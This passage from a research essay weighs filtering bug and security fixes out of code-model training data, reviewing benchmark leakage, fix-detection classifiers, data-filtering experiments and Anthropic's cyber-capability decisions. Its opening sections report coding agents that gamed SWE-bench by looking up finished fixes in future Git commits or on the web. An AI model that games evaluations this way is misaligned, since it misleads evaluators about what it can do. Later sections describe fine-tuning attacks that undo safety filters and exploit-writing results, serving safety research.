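*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives the cleanest measurement of the effect. It tested eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after removing the future commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The agents could still read all the history up to the start of each task, so these losses come from removing the future commits, apart from any random variation between runs.

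In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested a stricter setup at Cursor, which makes coding tools. The setup deleted the entire Git history, including earlier commits that an agent could legitimately consult, and blocked almost all internet access.

| Test | Model | Normal setup | Strict setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |
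| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Another model examined 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and judged that Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the Git history in 9%. Opus had retrieved the answer in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all the tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points in the strict setup. It could therefore probably have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some of the answers from training.

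The strict setup barely lowered the score of Opus 4.6, which had read Ghostscript's history to find a new bug. Later models seem to look for a finished answer more often. Jain also notes that agents did this more often when told to keep working without stopping.

The leak casts some doubt on the SWE-bench Verified scores of agents that could run Git commands, if the researchers used the older copies of the tasks. It shouldn't affect Zhu and colleagues' 13-point gain from pull requests, because the model couldn't explore the repository's history in their fixed routine.

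### The same bugs with and without the past

A fair test of whether past commits help an agent has to hide the fix and all later commits, then compare the same agent with and without the earlier history. In the largest such comparison, Shi and colleagues put information from one earlier commit into the agent's prompt. With their strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the agent repaired 545 Java bugs instead of 522, a gain of 4.4% that could be chance. It fixed 109 bugs that it had missed without history, but missed 86 that it had fixed without it.

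The small gain came entirely from bugs whose fixes only add lines, like the one in `parse_name`. For these, the agent got the history of a nearby line and repaired 174 bugs, compared with 147 without history. On all the other bugs, it repaired slightly fewer with history (371) than without (375). This is surprising, because those are the bugs for which Git can identify who last changed the faulty line. Perhaps history adds little when the agent already has the faulty line, and helps more when a line is missing because the agent then has less information.

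The researchers then repeated the experiment without telling the agent the exact faulty lines. Instead, they used a more realistic tool that ranks suspicious lines from test results. Its top ten included a line the developer had changed for only about 30% of the bugs. These are the shares of Java bugs repaired without history and with the best of three ways of supplying it:

| Model | Exact lines, without | Exact lines, with | Ranked lines, without | Ranked lines, with |
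|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.1% | 63.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 25.5% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15.1% | 24.8% | 10.5% | 17.5% |

With the ranked lines, only Qwen's gain on Java was statistically significant, and Qwen did slightly better on Python bugs without history. A wrong line leads to an unrelated commit, and Shi and colleagues think that such commits tend to mislead weaker models but that DeepSeek can ignore them.

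They also report a much larger gain, from 522 fixed bugs to 684, when they ran the agent once with each of the three kinds of history and counted a bug as fixed if any run succeeded. But they ran the agent without history only once, so some of the difference probably comes from having three tries, since even a small change to a prompt can change what an agent does.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, created the history themselves by having a model split 453 large changes into series of small commits. Coding agents had written the changes, each of which had broken a working test. The program still had to run after every commit so that the researchers could use `git bisect`, which finds where a failure began by repeatedly testing a version in the middle of the history. They then gave the commits and the search result to two other agents, whose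 success rates rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and from 30.8% to 36.0%.

Part of that gain must come from telling the agent which commit probably caused the failure, because two other ways of dividing the changes, without that hint, helped less. History could also hinder a repair. In one attempt, an agent kept reconsidering a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading commit message. The messages of silent fixes could have the same effect.

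Choosing the right part of the history is also a problem in real projects. *RETRACE* (2026), which studies agents that repair failing automatic builds, points out that a pull request can contain changes for many problems without recording which change solved which problem. Its system worked best when it used both the final patch and the steps that led to it.

### Filtering the training data leaves the log readable

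Claude needed only an ordinary copy of Ghostscript's repository and permission to run commands in it. It would still have had both if bug fixes had been removed from its training data.

Cursor's strict setup shows how much an organisation has to do to keep agents from consulting a project's history. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and allowed connections only to sites that supply software packages. A company can impose these limits on its own test machines but not on public repositories that an attacker downloads, and it would be odd to impose them on a customer who wants help with her own code. Removing the history would probably also make repair less successful, as PortGPT's lower score without its history tools suggests. Even without Git history, a user can still paste a diff into the prompt, as the Big Sleep team did.

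Filtering fixes out of the training data might still make the commit log less useful to a model. Claude had to recognise one commit among thousands as relevant to security, and a model that had never seen a fix in training might be worse at that. No experiment described here trained a model without fixes and then gave it a repository's history. In the results of Shi and colleagues, weaker models gained most from history when they had the right lines, and lost most of that advantage when they didn't. This hints that a filtered model might make good use of a well-chosen seed commit but struggle to choose one. In that case, a person or a tool that monitors repositories for security fixes could choose it.

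## Finding fixes and security fixes in a training corpus

Filtering bug fixes out of a training corpus requires finding them first. Commits and pull requests are easy to find because they have their own formats. Fixes are harder to spot in ordinary source files without their history, which make up much of a code corpus. Copied files often stay unpatched, so a corpus can contain a file from before a fix, from after it, or both, with nothing to show which version a file is.

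### Old bugs in The Stack v2

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) measured how often this happens in The Stack v2, the successor to The Stack. Git gives each version of a file an identifier calculated from its contents, so identical copies have the same identifier in every repository. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up these identifiers in World of Code, an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects. The archive holds over 26 billion file versions, almost 45 times as many as The Stack v2.

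A file version in The Stack v2 had a newer version if a commit in any project had changed it. The researchers counted that commit as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "problem", or "CVE" as a separate word.

| | Full collection | Smallest deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Different file versions | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
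| Share of those changed by a fix | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| Share of those where the fix names a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% |

For the deduplicated version, multiplying the figures gives an estimate of how many files contain a known vulnerability:

87.2 million × 10.18% × 14.36% × 1.88% ≈ 24,000

The researchers also searched the whole deduplicated version and found 19,944 such files, changed by commits that named 6,947 different CVEs. The estimate is somewhat high because the percentages come from samples, and for the last two rows the researchers sampled commits instead of files, which gives extra weight to files that many commits changed. The same multiplication for the full collection gives about 17 million files with a later fix and about 410,000 where the fix names a CVE, but nobody has checked these figures with a full count.

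Most of the fixes were not new when BigCode released the dataset in 2024. The median date of the commits that updated the files was June 2020.

Keyword matching produces both false positives and false negatives. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 random commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 38%. The search would also miss a fix with the message "Tidy length handling in parse_name", which contains none of the keywords. The CVE count, like VUDDY's search, misses every security fix that doesn't mention a CVE.

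The method also finds only exact copies. If someone had copied the invented parser before the fix and then added a single space, the copy would have a different identifier, and World of Code could not connect it to the fix.

A commit that names a CVE may change files that were never vulnerable. In the sample for the full collection, 845 such commits changed 20,765 files, an average of about 25 each. The deduplicated version has fewer than two files per commit, so its count is probably more reliable.

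These figures count the files with a known bug, but not how many of those files also appear in repaired form. Deduplication removes nearly identical files, so when a fix changed only two lines, it probably leaves just one version. If that is the old parser, a model would train on it as ordinary code, with no repaired version for comparison. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest replacing outdated files with newer versions. That would remove the known bug and add the length check, which would improve the examples of good code while still showing what the fix looked like.

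About 58% of the files in the collection are first versions that nobody ever changed, so they contain no fixes. The researchers suspect that people hardly used this code, in which case any bugs in it would have gone unnoticed.

### Models that repeat known bugs

A model trained on old bugs may learn to write them. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* on 16,899 Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement. They gave each model the code before the faulty statement and let it continue. OpenAI's Codex Davinci wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. The other 60% of its completions matched neither and were usually wrong.

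Developers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, but the data could still have included the faulty versions in copies that nobody had updated. Codex could also reproduce a bug without having memorised it. In each test case, a person wrote code that was plausible but wrong, and a model that predicts plausible code could make the same mistake.

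The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 commits before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the fix. This difference doesn't settle the question. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread into other projects, which would favour memorisation, but it may also be harder to notice, which would favour the other explanation.

Codex could often generate the fix for a bug it had written. When the researchers inserted an automatically generated comment before the statement, the number of fixes rose to 5,149, though the number of bugs also rose, to 5,329. These comments were generated from the repaired code, so some hinted at the fix, but comments generated from the faulty code still raised the number of fixes to 3,880. Codex also assigned about the same probability to its bugs as to its fixes, so a developer could not simply use such a model's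 confidence to find the buggy files in a corpus.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test with seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, comparing only the first line each model wrote. GPT-4o wrote the exact bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times. The other six wrote the exact fix more often than the exact bug. The two-to-one ratio of bugs to fixes found with Codex therefore did not recur, although the two tests used different collections of bugs.

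When GPT-4o's line was closer to the bug than to the fix, it was identical to the bug 82.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues interpret exact matches as a sign of memorisation, but short lines are often easy to guess. GPT-4o exactly reproduced 33.5% of ordinary lines from the same projects, while at the sites of old bugs it wrote either the exact bug or the exact fix 55.5% of the time. Two possible answers make a match more likely, but the other six models all had fewer exact matches at the bug sites than on ordinary lines. GPT-4o had therefore probably seen many of these bugs and their fixes, which is unsurprising because the test is public and popular.

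All of these models are old, and neither study tested whether a model trained without the buggy files would write fewer bugs.

### What a classifier can read

To remove only the security fixes, a developer can use a classifier that looks for them in the commit message, the diff and the surrounding code.

The commit message is the easiest place to look for security fixes. *PATCHSEEKER* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that one in four open-source projects fixes security bugs silently, but some uninformative messages still help a filter. One example it gives is a fix to Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds, with the message "[SECURITY-3037]". The message doesn't describe the vulnerability, but it shows that there was one, which is all a filter has to detect.

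A fix can also be silent because its developer did not realise that the bug was dangerous. *What Do They Fix?* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux kernel commit titled "Missing gc cancellations fixed", whose message mentions false warnings. The old code could free memory that a scheduled clean-up job would still use. The researchers wrote an attack that used this bug to control what the kernel executed next.

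When the commit message doesn't help, the diff alone is often not enough to identify a security fix. Storhaug and colleagues tested VulFixMiner, a classifier that reads only the changed code, on randomly chosen commits. It found only 1% of the security fixes, although 83% of the commits it flagged were correct. They had retrained it on a much larger dataset, so a lack of examples was probably not why it missed so many.

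The surrounding code can help, if the classifier gets the right parts of it. DualLM, the system that Li and colleagues built, sorts kernel security fixes by the kind of memory bug they repair. GPT-4 Turbo first reads the message and the diff, and answers if they indicate the type of bug. If they don't, a smaller model trained on the kernel's history gets a specially prepared extract:

1. A program collects the changed lines and selected code that affects them or depends on them.
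2. GPT-4 Turbo gives memory functions more descriptive names. For example, `put_cred` becomes `decrease_credential_reference_count`.
3. GPT-4 Turbo also removes repeated edits and changes that only reorganise the code.

The small model identified the type of memory bug in 54.5% of cases when given three unchanged lines on either side of each change, as in an ordinary diff, and in 81.8% with the full preparation. For `parse_name`, a more descriptive name for `copy_bytes` could indicate to the model that the function writes to memory.

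Across 946 kernel fixes with a CVE, DualLM had a precision of 87.7% (the share of its positive answers that were correct) and missed an average of 10.0% of the fixes of each type. Its accuracy was 90.3% when GPT-4 Turbo found a hint in the commit message or diff and 77.9% when it didn't. All these commits were already known to be security fixes, so the test doesn't show how well DualLM would find such fixes in a corpus.

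### Starting from the public catalogue

A filter could avoid some of these problems by starting from published CVEs and finding the fix for each one. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that 93.3% of CVEs in the US government's database have no explicit link to their fix.

Their system, PatchSeeker, turns the description of a vulnerability and each commit message into embeddings, lists of numbers that are meant to be close together when two texts have similar meanings. If a message is too short, another model reads the start of the diff and writes a longer one. Training then adjusts the embeddings. If d is the description, c₁ to cₙ are the candidate commits and cₖ is the real fix, the loss is:

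loss = −log [ exp(sim(d, cₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(d, cᵢ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how close two embeddings are, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the real fix moves closer to the description or the other commits move further away.

PatchSeeker included the real fix among its first ten suggestions for 87.1% of the vulnerabilities in its main test, and for 78.6% of a more recent set. An older system, PatchFinder, discarded the real fix in its first round for nearly 40% of the vulnerabilities in the main test. It discarded one fix even though the commit message began with the right CVE number.

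Favia, the system by Storhaug and colleagues, uses an agent to choose among the ten suggestions. For each candidate, the agent receives the repository as it was before the commit. It looks up the CVE, searches the code for the vulnerable component, and decides whether the change repairs it.

Storhaug and colleagues tested Favia and two earlier systems in two ways. In the easier test, they mixed the real fix with random commits from the same project. Many of those could be ruled out at a glance, such as a corrected typing error in the documentation. In the harder test, the candidates were the ten commits that PatchFinder had ranked highest. These are the results when all three systems used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B:

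| System | Random commits, precision | Random commits, recall | Similar commits, precision | Similar commits, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4VFD | 74% | 81% | 29% | 93% |
| CommitShield | 62% | 71% | 22% | 85% |
| Favia | 82% | 92% | 39% | 98% |

When tested on similar commits, even Favia was wrong about three in five of the commits it accepted. Testing on random commits, as earlier researchers often did, therefore makes such systems look much better than they would be in practice.

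Favia's 98% recall in the harder test is misleading because it excludes the 776 of 1,857 real fixes that PatchFinder's ranking had already lost. Including them lowers recall to about 57%.

The low precision, by contrast, may understate how well these tools would work as filters, because a filter doesn't need to match each commit to a particular CVE. In an example from the VLC media player, the CVE concerned a number that was cut from 64 bits to 32 while VLC downloaded an update. One candidate commit added a missing error check to code that prepares XML text. CommitShield and LLM4VFD accepted it because it prevented "undefined behavior", and Favia correctly rejected it because it changed a different component. Some of the commits counted as errors in this test may have fixed other vulnerabilities, and a filter should remove those too.

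Cost is another obstacle. Storhaug and colleagues estimate that Favia would cost about $0.13 per commit at GPT-5.2's February 2026 prices. At that rate, examining the Linux kernel's 1.4 million commits would cost about $180,000, and examining CommitPack's 57.7 million would cost about $7.5 million. A company that trains large models could afford this, but it would probably run a cheaper classifier first, and any fix that classifier missed would stay in the corpus.

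### Finding fixes without a CVE

Searching from the catalogue misses fixes for uncatalogued vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues tried a broader search on 5,140 commits from 2024 in a long-term support branch of the kernel, which receives mainly fixes. Because DualLM accepts only security fixes, they first used other classifiers to pick out the security fixes from these commits.

PatchRNN was no use for picking out security fixes because it labelled nearly 97% of the commits as such. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged commits and found that 22% were security fixes. Because PatchRNN had flagged almost everything, 22% is also a rough estimate for the whole set, which would be about 1,100 commits. GraphSPD, another classifier, selected only 403 commits, so it must have missed many security fixes.

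DualLM labeled 142 of those 403 as fixes for out-of-bounds memory access or use of memory after its release, the two most dangerous kinds of memory bug. The researchers confirmed 90 of them, a precision of 63.4%. Of the 52 mistakes, 31 were commits that GraphSPD should have filtered out.

They did not measure the recall of the whole search, but another result gives an upper bound. SID, an older tool with fixed rules, correctly identified 42 fixes of the same two kinds, 34 of which GraphSPD had rejected. There were therefore at least 124 such fixes, and GraphSPD and DualLM together found at most 73% of them.

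Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, a hobby project, watches ten open-source projects and tries to identify security fixes before anyone announces the vulnerability. A small model reads each new commit and passes suspicious ones to a larger model. In *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, its author reports the results of the first three months:

| Result | Commits flagged |
|---|---|
| Matched to a published CVE | 47 |
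| Confirmed only by a separate AI agent | 64 |
| False alarms | 41 |
| Total | 152 |

The precision is 73% if the agent's judgments are right. The author first reviewed the findings by hand but stopped because it took too long. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many security fixes the tool missed.

The tool flagged 35 of the 47 fixes with a CVE before the CVE was published, on average two days earlier. For the web framework Next.js, one warning came almost 27 days early. Running the tool cost about $5 a week after the author introduced the smaller model.

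The author attributes much of this success to asking whether a commit fixes a vulnerability rather than whether code is vulnerable, because commit messages often help answer the first question. Most false alarms came from commits whose messages gave no useful context. The tool is probably weakest on silent fixes for the same reason, though the published results can't confirm this.

### When security fixes are rare

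As with VulnBERT, a classifier's precision falls when the commits it looks for are rare. Security fixes may have been a fifth of the commits in the kernel's support branch, but they are much rarer in a full history. Storhaug and colleagues report 9,981 CVEs for the kernel by the end of 2025. If each had one fix, those fixes would be about 0.7% of the kernel's 1.4 million commits.

*Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the details of 100 vulnerabilities, each with its real fix and one wrong commit. The model accepted 72 of the real fixes and 11 of the wrong commits, for a recall of 72% and a precision of 86.7%. Some of the 28 fixes it missed were silent.

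Suppose a classifier had the same error rates on a corpus of one million commits, of which 0.7% were security fixes:

- It would flag 72% of the 7,000 security fixes, or 5,040.
- It would also flag 11% of the 993,000 other commits, or about 109,000.
- Only 5,040 of the roughly 114,000 flagged commits would be security fixes, a precision of 4.4%.

In general, if s is the share of security fixes in the corpus, r is the recall and f is the share of other commits flagged by mistake:

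precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

The classifier would keep its precision of 86.7% on this corpus only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,300 of the other commits, instead of one in nine.

The real error rates could be lower, because most commits in a corpus would be easier to reject than a wrong candidate for a particular CVE. But they could also be higher, because gpt-oss-20b had the description of the vulnerability, which a filter would not have for an uncatalogued bug.

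A more cautious classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more security fixes. The code-only models of Loose and colleagues found at most 20% of security fixes when they wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary commits. On the same million commits, they would flag about 5,000 ordinary commits and at most 1,400 security fixes, a precision of at most 22%.

A developer filtering a corpus might prefer the first classifier, even though its 109,000 false alarms would make it useless to someone reviewing the results by hand. It would remove about 11% of the commits, most of them false alarms, and leave 1,960 security fixes. The cautious classifier would remove less than 1% of the commits but leave at least 5,600 security fixes.

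## What filtering would remove and what it would cost

Even a developer who could identify fixes perfectly would have to decide how much to remove. The narrowest filter would drop only commits that name a CVE, and the broadest would drop every commit and pull request. Neither filter would remove ordinary source files.

### Four possible cuts

The last two columns of this table are inferences, because none of the studies described here trained a model without fix commits and then measured both how well it repaired code and how well it found vulnerabilities.

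| Cut | What goes | What remains | Likely effect on repair (inferred) | Likely effect on variant analysis (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits naming a CVE | The best-labelled security fixes | Old and repaired versions in snapshots; all silent fixes | Almost none | Very small |
| Commits classified as security fixes | Most security fixes, and many false alarms | Old and repaired versions in snapshots; the fixes that the classifier missed | Small, but larger for vulnerabilities | Small to moderate |
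| All bug-fix commits | Perhaps a fifth of all commits | Old and repaired versions in snapshots; commits that add features or tidy code | Moderate, or small if later training is good | Moderate at most |
| All histories | Every commit, pull request and review | Old and repaired versions in snapshots, with no record of the change | As above, with less practice at editing | As above, with less practice at reading history |

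The first cut would mainly remove the connection between a CVE number and the code that fixed it. A model might then be worse at recalling a particular vulnerability, but its training data would still contain thousands of similar length checks in other code.

The most direct evidence on the second cut comes from VRepair, which kept most of its score on vulnerabilities when trained without labelled security fixes. A large model would probably lose less, because it has many more sources to learn from. The developer would also lose a good deal of harmless material to the classifier's false alarms.

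The damage from the third cut would depend on the rest of the training. Extra development history helped much less when models later learned from many good agent traces. Bug fixes are only part of that history, though presumably the most useful part for repair. But those models had already seen some history in pretraining, so a model that had never seen a fix might lose more.

The fourth cut needs no classifier and is the only one that would reliably remove silent fixes. But it would also remove every example of one developer changing another's code, including commits that only add features. The latest snapshot of the invented parser would still contain `parse_name`, which has a length check, a few lines away from `parse_note`, which lacks one.

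Security advisories, textbooks and conference talks also explain bugs such as missing length checks in detail, and Linux developers email each other patches. A developer who wanted to keep a model from learning about these bugs would have to filter all of these sources as well as the commits.

### What researchers have filtered so far

The best-known filtering experiments removed biology and medicine, which are easier to recognise than security fixes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

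1. A program looked for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept every document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier read the other documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

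The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the unwanted topics when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas an attacker can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

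The filter offered no protection when the model could read the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

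In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. A classifier marked each medical token, and they either masked the loss on it or replaced it with a blank. This let them keep the rest of a news story that mentioned a disease in passing.

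The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained with medical tokens blanked out, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but matched it on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

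Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of classifier errors by randomly switching some of its labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, and a large enough model will still learn the other subjects from the remaining data, though all of them somewhat less well.

### Pushing the knowledge out

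Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and used the removed documents to train the model in the wrong direction. They ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content and removed the top fifth, measured in tokens. If θ stands for the model's weights, η for the size of a training step and L for the loss, an ordinary step on the remaining text lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

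After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

The constant c controls the strength of the extra step. It was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest, which had about a billion parameters and is the one whose results are shown here. The loss columns give the increase in loss over an unfiltered model on the correct answers to test questions, so a high number is good for medicine and bad for the other subjects.

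| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with steps in the wrong direction | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

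The extra steps made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, compared with three times for the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, perhaps 1.5 million words.

These figures look far worse for filtering than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a filter as undone when the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, which a model can probably achieve partly by learning the style of those articles. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions.

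### What it costs to undo a filter

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much it takes to recover capabilities lost to filtering. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

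In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 but did not affect predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the proteins that had been filtered out restored the lost performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training data.

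For biological weapons, obtaining that data may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the collection they used and its tests cost its creators more than $200,000, although it contained only fairly harmless material. An attacker seeking bug fixes would not face this obstacle, because anyone can download CommitPack or copy the original repositories from GitHub.

The protein study also found signs that models learn about one subject from another. As model size increased, a model trained on filtered data improved on viral mutations 36% as much as an unfiltered one, even though its training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. The estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, and the filter had almost no effect for some virus families.

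### Is finding bugs like knowing medicine?

Security fixes are harder to filter by keyword than medical text because they often have no distinctive vocabulary. The line `if (len > sizeof(r->name))` contains nothing to put on a blocklist, and similar lines appear in code that never had a bug. Rathi and Radford's result on labelling errors is discouraging here, because classifiers for security fixes make far more mistakes than theirs did.

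O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more basic distinction: filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. They offer this as an explanation for why their results differed from those of other researchers, who had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

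Some security knowledge is hard for a model to get without reading about it, such as which line fixed a certain CVE or how to get past a particular defence in Chrome. But a model can learn to notice a missing check from general code, because nearly all well-written code contains checks. BugLab's detector learned to find real bugs from ordinary Python packages with artificial mistakes added, and DeepDebug got much of its repair skill from Java files and English text.

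A model can also learn from short passages scattered through its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases in a few of the English documents it was trained on. A corpus without commits would still contain many short passages about bugs, such as comments explaining why a check is there.

I therefore expect the results from medicine to apply to facts about particular vulnerabilities and techniques for exploiting them, but only weakly to the search for variants. My evidence is indirect, and a fairly simple experiment could show that I am wrong. Researchers would train two models of the same size, one on a corpus with bug fixes and one on a corpus with the same amount of ordinary code in their place. They would then give both models the same later training and compare how well they repair code and find unfixed variants,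 with and without access to a project's history.

Token-level filtering might be more selective than any option in the table. With commits in StarCoder's format, a developer could keep the loss on the new code but mask it on the commit message to remove practice at diagnosis. The masking test by Muennighoff and colleagues doesn't show whether this would work, and the new code would still teach the model where a check belongs.

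The method in *DETER* seems poorly suited to code. Raising the loss on the fix to `parse_name` would make the model less likely to write length checks, and so more likely to write vulnerable programs.

### What Anthropic left out of Claude's training

The closest thing to a real-world test is Anthropic's attempt to make some of its models good at programming without making them equally good at hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. The announcement doesn't include the method or the size of any effect.

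Anthropic still called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, and gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* gives its scores as 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's safety report that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. Coding may therefore have improved slightly more than cyber ability. But without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the experiment caused any such difference.

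For the next two Opus models, Anthropic described a simpler approach. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic does not offer to the general public:

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
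|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox bugs, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The first row matters most for variant analysis. The models searched about 830 parts of fully patched open-source programs, with no hint about where a bug might be. Opus 5 found crashes in twice as many parts as Opus 4.8 did, and in almost as many as Mythos 5 did, even though Anthropic had not trained it for this. Anthropic attributes the gain to the model's greater general ability.

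Opus 5's coding had improved over the same period. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering, and came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5's best score on Cursor's coding test, though Fable 5 is a stronger general model. Anthropic also gave Opus 5 a real bug in a package manager. The model found the cause and handled an unusual case that the project's own patch had missed. The repair required noticing where somebody else's fix fell short, which is also how people find variants.

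Opus 5 remained clearly behind Mythos 5 at turning bugs into attacks. Leaving cyber tasks out of its training might have held it back, because exploitation requires specialised techniques. Mythos 5 may also be the more capable model, and Anthropic has not published a version of either model with the opposite training for comparison. The gap also varied by task. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small simulated company networks, and completed one of them in eight of ten attempts.

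Opus 5 probably learned from many bug fixes, so none of this tests the effect of filtering them out. "Cyber tasks" most naturally means exercises a developer gives a model in later training. Anthropic describes the rest of the data only as a mixture of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which it cleaned by removing duplicates and using classifiers. It doesn't mention removing commits or security fixes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The model's results suggest only that leaving out security exercises won't keep a good programming model from finding bugs.

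### Why Anthropic allows the search for bugs in source code

For Opus 5, Anthropic relies on classifiers that monitor use of the model. They block attempts to write exploits, break into networks, or find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software without its source code. But they let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which the classifiers for Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic later allowed this for Fable 5.1 too, according to that model's system card.

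Anthropic's first reason is that looking for bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, so a ban gets in the way of ordinary programmers. Its second is that people who have only the compiled program are more often attackers, while those with the source code are more often its developers. Anthropic expected the new classifiers to interrupt users about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

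The second reason is weaker for open-source projects, where attackers can read the same code as everyone else. A search for `parse_note` would look the same whether the user wanted to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic is in effect betting that defenders will use the permission more than attackers will. A filter on training data would be much cruder, since it would reduce the ability for every user of the model, including the programmer checking her own work.

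### When filtering might be worth it

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, and users can remove trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. An attacker would have to add any ability that filtering had kept the model from learning. Even partly reducing an ability could stop people who lack the skill or patience to train a model, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some actors may not be able to fine-tune one.

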